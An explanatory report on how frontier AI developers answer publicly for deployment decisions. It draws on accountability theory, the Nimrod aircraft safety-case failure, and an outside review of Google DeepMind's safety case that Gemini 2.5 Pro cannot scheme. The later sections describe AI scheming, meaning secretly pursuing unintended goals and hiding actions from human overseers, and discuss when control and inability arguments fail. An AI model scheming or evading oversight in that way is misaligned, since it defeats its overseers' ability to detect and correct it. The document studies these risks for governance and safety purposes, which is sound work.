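# Verifiable public reporting of frontier AI deployment decisions and safety case duties

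## What it means to answer publicly for a deployment decision

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of the same abilities could help a person break into a network or build a weapon. Developers must therefore decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They make this decision themselves and publish documents to explain it. Customers and the public rely on these documents because they have little other information about the decision.

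Deployment decisions cover releasing a model, widening access to it, using it inside the company, and withholding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In research, staff train and test a model in isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI opens it to people and organisations more broadly. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI gave GPT‑6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Internal use counts as deployment because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

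Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group can recommend approval or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, but according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, leadership makes the final decision. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so readers cannot tell which decisions the group saw.

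### What developers publish

Developers give most of their public explanation for a deployment decision in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, in which it commits to applying particular safeguards when its models reach particular dangerous capabilities. A system card is published with a particular model and gives the developer's account of how it kept those commitments, including the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied.

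Twelve developers published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) finds the same parts in each: thresholds of dangerous capability, a commitment to test whether a model has crossed them, and a consequence if it has. OpenAI, for example, committed not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reached the "Critical" threshold, it required safeguards during development too, whether or not it planned to release the model.

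The frameworks differ beyond that common core. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but developers set different thresholds, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a test result and the threshold. Some commit to deleting a dangerous model and others only to pausing its development. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the policies share. The list includes conditions for halting development and "accountability", by which METR means internal and external oversight that encourages a company to carry out its own policy.

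Developers have also promised to explain their deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's commitment to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its capability results, "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other decisive context. This is a rather good statement of what the public should get. But OpenAI added that it may redact or summarise the material where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety, and OpenAI itself decides what is necessary.

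A reader must also know which promise applies. OpenAI has a second policy for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two policies overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on statutory thresholds of computing power. A release could satisfy one policy and raise questions under the other.

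### Why outsiders cannot see the evidence

A long system card may still leave readers unable to check it. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outside assessors sometimes get more access, but they work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

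Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, examines the current practice of publishing a safety argument and inviting outside testers in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026). Tang writes that even if anyone can read the inspector's software, no outsider can confirm that the system under inspection is the one people will use, or that the test record is complete.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would itself help that person, and a full description of a safeguard would help anyone trying to get around it. Developers also have trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to confidential information, so that the rest of society could rely on their conclusions as investors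 rely on those of financial auditors.

Ajeya Cotra, who has investigated an AI incident for METR and writes in a personal capacity, thinks this gets the order wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that company claims about losing control of AI systems are currently too general for anybody to verify or disprove, so companies and outside investigators first need to produce and publish much more concrete evidence. If an evaluator examines a company and publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence would let other scientists judge the evaluator, and it would involve people who could be harmed by an accident but have less to gain from speed. Cotra accepts that redactions are unavoidable and that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie.

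Both positions would give outsiders access inside the company, but they differ on what the public should receive afterwards. Cotra's position is stronger wherever publication is safe, because readers given only an expert's verdict must trust the expert instead of the developer and have no new way to find errors. Where publication would be dangerous, an auditor with confidential access is the only check available.

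### Accountability as a relation

Publishing more documents would not by itself make a developer accountable. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, has observed that nobody can be against accountability, and that the word has come to cover almost anything people like in government. He therefore defines it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. A developer that publishes a great deal may well have the virtue even if nobody can hold it to account.

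The relation has three stages. The actor first informs the forum about what it did and, after a failure, usually has to justify its conduct. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may bring consequences ranging from fines to a minister's resignation to bad publicity. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes a failing and leaves parliament to act. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include sanctions or stop at reporting and debate. Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, even if nobody ever uses them, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

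Bovens explicitly says that transparency is not enough for accountability, since openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, anyone can read a system card, but nobody in particular has a right to an answer about it, and a developer breaks no rule by ignoring a researcher's question.

Under Bovens's account, a developer that publishes a framework, draws criticism in the press and loses customers over it has gone through all three stages of accountability, at least in a thin sense. Bovens allows obligations that an actor imposes on itself, counts journalists among the possible forums, and treats a damaged reputation as a real consequence. But the press can judge only what it can find out, so the problem of evidence remains.

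Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, sorts accountability forums into superiors, elected representatives, courts, administrative overseers such as auditors and inspectors, and professional peers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fall under internal accountability, which Bovens treats as indispensable to the other kinds but not in itself public. He also describes what Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to identify who should answer for a decision because many people contributed to it. A release handled by testers, advisers, executives and directors is a clear example. Bovens was writing about public managers and largely set aside purely private firms, so his scheme fits AI companies by analogy. The analogy is weakest on obligation, because a company has no equivalent of a parliament above it unless a law creates one.

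### McCandless and public answering

Henry McCandless, who worked in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, extended the argument to the private sector and was much more specific about what an answer should contain. His paper *The Elected Representative's Role in Public Accountability* defines responsibility as the obligation to act and accountability as the obligation to answer for one's actions. A developer can take its responsibility seriously, testing carefully and fixing the problems it finds, and still fail to answer for any of it.

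In July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron ruined the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, McCandless and the accounting professor Ernest Pavlock wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about its plan for a new board to oversee auditors. In *Ensuring That External Audit Serves the Public Interest*, they objected that the plan gave the board powers to police and punish, but nobody would have to answer to the public. They wanted the board to report what it intended to do and why, its performance standards, its results, and what it had learned and how it had applied those lessons.

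Those four parts apply fairly easily to an AI release. The developer would state what the release is for, who benefits and who bears the risk. Before it knew the test results, it would state the level of risk it was prepared to accept. Some months later, it would report what had happened, how that differed from what it expected, and what it had changed as a result. Pavlock and McCandless add two demands. Before they decide, authorities should report how fully they have informed themselves. For a developer, this means listing both the tests it ran and the tests it did not. Authorities should also state in advance who will answer for what, and when.

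Bovens treats accountability as retrospective by nature, although he grants that the prospect of it shapes conduct beforehand. By contrast, most of the standards that Pavlock and McCandless propose apply before the act, because people who learn of an intention in time can still support it, change it or stop it. Such early notice is clearly valuable for a model release. Developers already give a little of it by publishing safety frameworks, which set standards before any given model exists. Their reporting after release is weaker, because a system card is published with the model and so cannot contain the results of releasing it.

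Pavlock and McCandless also say that the answer has to come from the "directing minds", the people who actually control what the organisation does, who may not leave it to subordinates or auditors. Outside examiners test whether the answer is fair and complete. Much of the benefit is supposed to come from the prospect of that test, because people who must answer publicly, and who know that a misleading answer will soon come out, have reason to behave better in the first place.

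That expectation is optimistic. McCandless himself had already recognized in 1994 that officials who expect their audience only to look for faults will disclose as little as they can. AI developers would do the same. If the law punished every admitted weakness, vague reports would be the safest, which is a reason to penalize false and missing answers more heavily than candid bad news.

### Disclosure, answering, verification and sanction

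Debates about AI transparency often conflate four things. Disclosure means making information available. Answering means explaining a decision, and the standard behind it, to people who can ask questions. Verification means checking whether the claims are true. Sanction means imposing a consequence on a developer that has broken its duty.

Suppose that a developer has promised not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks unless its safeguards reliably block harmful requests. It then releases such a model and reports in the system card that the safeguards blocked 97 per cent of harmful requests in a test. The company has disclosed a result, but it has not yet answered for its decision to release the model, because it has not explained why 97 per cent is enough or what figure would have stopped the release.

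When legislators then ask about this, the chief executive replies that the company had fixed a minimum of 95 per cent before testing, explains why an attacker who got through the remaining gap could do little damage, and takes responsibility for the approval. Outsiders can now dispute the reasoning, and some might find 95 per cent far too low, but they still cannot tell whether the 97 per cent figure is true.

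An independent assessor gets access to the company's records and repeats the test on the released model. The safeguards block only 80 per cent. The company had run its own test with an extra filter, then removed the filter before launch to make the product faster. The assessor publishes this, so there has been verification. The company regrets the discrepancy but keeps selling the model unchanged, and no law, contract or internal rule attaches any consequence to the finding. There is a sanction only when a regulator fines the company, a large customer leaves, or the company has to withdraw the model until it restores the filter.

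A regulator could also fine a developer for filing its report a week late without ever reading the report. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, aims to connect disclosure with scrutiny. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify", which is also the title of their paper.

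A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in particular conditions. It is a demanding way to answer for a decision because it ties each claim to its grounds. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases into its process. An audit is independent verification against a stated standard that ends in a formal conclusion. Paperwork compliance means producing the required documents without doing the safety work or scrutiny they should record. Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, warn that auditing too could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

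Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation displays one formal structure to the world and conducts its business by another. Zhu looked for signs of decoupling in the safety frameworks by comparing successive versions and checking whether readers could learn what had changed from the developer's own account of each revision. Across eight revisions for which developers published an account, the accounts did not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent). The figure falls to 30 per cent if naming the class of commitment affected is enough to count. Changes that loosened a commitment went unidentified more often (70 per cent) than changes that tightened one (52 per cent).

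The gap runs in the direction decoupling would predict, though Zhu does not infer any intent to hide. The result calls for some caution because language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checking, and they agreed least on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The texts also do not show whether the safety work itself got worse, since a company may loosen a rule for sound reasons. But an auditor who tests a company against its current framework will take every unannounced change as the new baseline, and may find that the company fully complies with a promise it has weakened.

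### Four questions for any reporting duty

A duty is an obligation stated clearly enough that a reader can tell who must do what, by when, to what standard, and what would count as a breach. A reader can use four questions to judge whether an arrangement makes a developer answer for its decisions.

1. Is the duty specific enough to be broken? OpenAI's promise to minimise risks "sufficiently" is hard to break, since the company decides what suffices. Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the pace of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that the revised text refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates, which leaves much more room for argument.

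2. Does the report state the decision and its grounds? A reader should be able to find out which model the company released and to whom, who approved it, what standard they applied, and which evidence counted against release. Test scores without these are disclosure only.

3. Can an outsider find the report false? This depends on who the outsider is and what the company lets them see. It also depends on the wording, because no amount of access will help anyone to disprove a claim that is compatible with every result.

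4. What follows if it is false? The consequence may be a fine, a halt to deployment, a lost contract or a public correction, and it may come from someone other than the person who found the error. If nothing at all follows, the developer has been supplying information at its own discretion.

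## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that became paperwork

AI developers took the safety case from older industries, some of which have been legally required to write one for decades. Britain's offshore oil industry came under this duty after a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a major oil production platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. The disaster killed 167 people, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

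Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of regulations on every offshore installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). The Department of Energy ran this system and was also responsible for getting oil out of the sea quickly. Cullen concluded that the department's narrow rule-making had held back offshore safety by "many years", The Independent reported. Under fixed rules, an operator can comply fully and still have a hazard on its platform that the rule-makers never thought of.

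According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, the government accepted Cullen's proposal that operators should keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. From 31 May 1993, new regulations required an operator to submit a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it before starting operations. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, dates full implementation to November 1995. Officials called the rules behind the regime "goal-setting" because they state the required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it.

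Charles Woolfson criticized that freedom in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, arguing that the industry used the language of goal-setting to resist specific targets and keep wide discretion. His objection applies more strongly to AI developers, which also choose their own means and mostly do not need a regulator to accept their safety argument before releasing a model.

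### The loss of XV230

Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced a similar duty for military aircraft in September 2002, including the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. In 2006 the RAF lost Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry.

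He had no statutory powers, worked on Ministry of Defence premises and had some ministry staff on his team. Hugh Pennington nevertheless wrote in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the accident. On 2 September 2006, within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings of fire and smoke. They carried out their emergency drills and turned for Kandahar airfield, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

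The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the ducting in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct, which could reach 400 degrees. All three changes had been in place for more than a decade when engineers began writing a safety case for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called this work the best opportunity to find the flaws, and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

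### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence unit that managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005.

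A safety case for an aircraft starts from a list of hazards. Its authors assess how likely and how severe an accident from each hazard would be, then show what keeps the risk acceptable. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning without a risk category. Many of the entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlapped, and the fire risk from the hot-air duct, listed as Hazard H73, was in both.

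According to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had properly completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, and it signed off the work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work too, without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

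The project team then rated the outstanding hazards, classing H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave considered the basis for these ratings manifestly inadequate and unrealistic. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, part of the same hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturers. According to his review, which is more exact, the ministry's own team did the third phase and accepted the fatal risk as tolerable. Outsourcing therefore explains much about the quality of the reports, but not the team's decision to accept that risk.

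QinetiQ's role is especially relevant to proposals for auditing AI developers, because much of the debate about such audits concerns access, and QinetiQ could have read the reports but did not. Its signature made an unchecked document look checked, which was arguably worse than having no adviser at all. The sign-off also broke the relevant regulations and standards, and the project team had failed to follow its own safety management plan, but neither breach grounded the aircraft. The breach would have been much harder to miss if the rules had required the first page to state how many hazards were still open, and had barred acceptance while any of them was catastrophic.

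Haddon-Cave also identified and criticised the people responsible: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two people at QinetiQ and two successive heads of the organisation that ran defence logistics. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and apologised unreservedly, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. With responsibility spread across so many people, outsiders learned who should answer for the safety case only three years after the crash. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands in his work on accountability.

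### How the work turned into paperwork

The people who prepared the safety case mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the exercise as a matter of ticking boxes. This reasoning was poor because a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of an accident that needs fuel to reach one hot surface at the wrong moment. The record was not clean either. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had grown used to the leaks, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The aircraft had also changed, since it was older, had new refuelling equipment and was flying more often in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

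BAE Systems spent four years and several hundred thousand pounds on the safety case documents. No engineers or other personnel at RAF Kinloss, the home of the Nimrod MR2 fleet, helped to draw them up, and very few knew that the safety case existed. The people at Kinloss were best placed to challenge the assumption because they knew how crews actually flew and maintained the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found similar habits in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, produced very long reports, partly to justify their invoices. The reports often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers had to search for the few that could destroy an aircraft. Reports on older aircraft often just compiled decades-old design documents and left out the effects of age. The consultants set out to show that the equipment was safe, so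 they seldom asked what might make it unsafe. An AI developer that publishes a system card of several hundred pages could easily bury its most serious finding in the same way.

Auditors did not correct this, because they tended to examine the process rather than the argument. Cullen, the judge behind the offshore regulations, had heard the same complaint some years earlier, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told him that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Other witnesses criticised the use of outside consultants and documents written mainly to satisfy the regulations. So the same faults had appeared on the railways as in the armed forces, within about a decade of the offshore regulations.

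Financial pressure and reorganisation made things worse. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* records that the Defence Logistics Organisation aimed to cut output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had already warned of conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of the budget. Few people had much reason to reopen a finished safety case and find an expensive problem in it.

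### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He agreed with researchers at the University of York that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and say where more work is needed. Having to list the remaining work makes it harder for an author to pass over an open hazard.

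Haddon-Cave wanted each type of aircraft to have a single, concise Risk Case, backed by a single risk register and maintained throughout its life. The regulator would own the Risk Case, and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He summed up the standard in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also wanted the workings to be visible, like the pipes on the outside of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

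The home-grown rule would do little for AI. It addressed a military problem, in which the people writing the safety case knew too little about the aircraft in use. AI developers already write their own safety cases, and the staff who know a model best work for the company that wants to release it. Haddon-Cave's principle of independence is more useful here. He wanted safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement to be thoroughly independent, so that the people who check the work do not answer to the people who run the operation.

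He made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons about plans for a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new name for safety cases did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for people who write and review them, still uses the term "safety case", although its chapter on common pitfalls draws on the Nimrod. The nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the same shortcomings.

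### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Haddon-Cave thought the method was sound but had been used badly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the method itself invites bad use. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that certification regimes differ greatly in how they decide that a risk is acceptable and in what evidence they require. Her best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) defends the approach, but acknowledges that the problems Leveson identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites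 the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

The bias could also affect regulators. In a mailing-list discussion, *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators start to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias may be impossible to produce.

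In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer on the same mailing list described knowing companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and seeing no systematic bias among the assessors. The engineer did see bias where the rules were weak, as in a software standard that lets developers claim a program is "proven in use" based on adequate documentation. The Nimrod safety case relied on much the same claim about the aircraft.

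This is one person's experience, and it would show only that safety cases are no worse than the alternatives, since assessors might be biased under those too. The Nimrod case does not settle the argument either, because people believed the aircraft was safe before the document was written, and that belief might well have corrupted a checklist too. But the safety case made the belief look like the result of analysis, which fits Leveson's worry much better than Ladkin's reply.

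Direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents is scarce. HSE formally evaluated the offshore regulations, but a comparison of accidents before and after 1993 could not isolate the effect of the safety case, because Cullen's 106 recommendations also covered design, equipment, evacuation and workforce involvement. Parliament had also passed an Act to protect offshore workers from victimisation (Barrell, 1992). Major disasters are so rare that a decade without one may be little evidence of improvement. The Nimrod is weak evidence against safety cases, because people studied its safety case only after it had failed.

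Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the critics' objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They answer doubts about whether safety cases work by saying that critics could ask the same question of every safety activity. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with something equally untested, but it gives little help to a regulator deciding how far to trust one. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites other critics, who say that a safety case expresses uncertainty poorly and that its value depends on the regulatory culture around it.

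Both sides have reason to want someone to challenge the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, wrote that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to challenge its assumptions. He added that the second person is too often missing. On the Nimrod, the adviser hired to challenge the safety case signed it without reading it. A law that requires only the document leaves the challenge to whoever happens to read it.

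## The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, a group of safety engineers and AI researchers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set out to find flaws in the argument, which nobody did for the Nimrod safety case. They worked almost entirely from what DeepMind had published, so their review is also a fair measure of how much outsiders can learn from a published argument alone.

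### The parts of a safety case

Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on two papers from 2024. In one of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI divide a safety case into four parts. The scope identifies the system, the setting in which people will use it, and how long the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that would together establish it, and the evidence supports those claims. The developer bears the burden of proof, because readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

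Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the annual probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million, and the top claim is that the model meets it. The sub-claims are that experts have identified the capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, and that this model has none of them. As evidence, the developer supplies the results of the expert consultation, its own test reports and scripts, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how far the model might improve after release. The case allows for a year of improvement in the software around the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

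A reviewer then asks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim, and whether the evidence supports each of them. A defeater is a specific reason to answer no. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, for example because the experts missed a dangerous capability. Others remove the reason for believing a claim that may still be true, as when a test turns out to contain an error. The developer can respond by providing better evidence or narrowing the claim. The developer should then estimate the risk from any remaining doubt, called residual doubt, and explain why that risk is acceptable.

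A developer cannot meet this standard just by showing that it followed its own safety framework. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

### Four kinds of argument

The other founding paper sorts the possible arguments by how powerful the AI system is. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four:

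- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause great harm but behaves well anyway.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers assert that the system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use inability arguments, because developers already had methods for testing dangerous capabilities. They thought system cards arguably already contained implicit arguments of this kind. The other three kinds of argument had no well-established methods. Buhl and colleagues also warned that test results could become less informative as models learned to change their behaviour to pass.

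These categories are still in use, but since 2024 developers have started to publish safety cases, which they had mostly only promised before, and researchers have become more explicit about how the simpler arguments will stop working. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both assume that a system's capabilities stay below some limit. A control argument relies on human testers who play the attacker and do at least as well as the model would. Their doing so becomes hard to believe once the model is as good as human experts, and the developer would then have to argue that the model can be trusted.

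The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches and tests advanced AI, made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024. It publishes "sketches", which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and "templates", which developers can fill in for their own systems. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute admitted that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They did not know how to word the top claim, how to put a number on confidence, or how far a test result generalises.

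### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

DeepMind researchers published their safety case in 2025. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that a model would need both stealth, the ability to hide its actions from human overseers as skillfully as the most skilled people could, and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. They then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

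The six reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. For some, it was their first work on safety cases. A DeepMind researcher clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the review began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not see internal records.

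The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model. The model card, a short document published with the model, cites the case, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The reviewers chose to judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the paper only as research, many of the gaps they found are unsurprising and matter mainly as a warning to anyone who would use the paper to justify a release.

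Others also struggled to find out how Google had assessed this model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a group of British lawmakers complained that Google had delayed its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the model card lacked substantive detail about outside testing. DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The safety argument was long and unusually explicit, but it had still left the basis for the release unclear.

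### What the case covered

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would just adopt the group's opinion. At this stage they found many of the problems that the review eventually identified, and those with more experience of AI and safety work found more. The reviewers then checked whether the case specified what it was about.

| Question | What DeepMind left open | What the reviewers did |
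|---|---|---|
| What does the top claim cover? | The diagram says the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but the text argues only about scheming | Recommended a narrower claim, or further arguments for the other routes to harm |
| What counts as severe harm? | The paper has no definition, and DeepMind had written elsewhere that this was for society to decide | Adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident |
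| What is the system? | It could be the bare model, or the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software | Drew up a model with eleven components, only one of which DeepMind's tests covered |
| Who will use it? | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Considered both and judged the exposure substantial either way |
| How long does the case hold? | It covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit | Asked for stated events, such as a model update, that would trigger a new assessment |

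The system boundary is especially important for an inability argument because the software around a model can make up for what the model lacks. Tests of a model alone may show that it knows little about its circumstances, but they would miss any information it gets from its instructions or from stored notes of earlier work.

The time limit is also a problem, because the safety case depends on DeepMind's models lacking certain abilities, including planning and understanding their circumstances. DeepMind is trying to improve both because customers want them.

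The reviewers also looked for the records that engineers in other industries keep alongside a safety case, such as a log of hazards and a target for how far to reduce each risk. How much rigour a safety case needs depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and whether anyone could stop it once it began. DeepMind had not published an analysis of these factors, so the reviewers made their own and concluded that the case called for a very high level of rigour. They could not tell whether DeepMind lacked this analysis and the other records or had kept them private.

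### Rebuilding the argument with Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby introduced in 2021. The method is meant to establish "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so it was not an independent trial of the method.

The method adds stricter rules to an ordinary diagram of claims, arguments and evidence. When an author uses sub-claims to support a larger claim, the author must state why they are enough. The author cannot link evidence directly to a claim, and must instead explain why the evidence supports it. The author must also record every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) and either answer it or justify accepting the risk.

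DeepMind's argument broke several of these rules. For instance, DeepMind offered its tests as evidence for the sub-claim that the test tasks reflected the stealth a model would need in the real world, but gave no argument that the tasks did so. It also left important terms without precise definitions and several defeaters unanswered.

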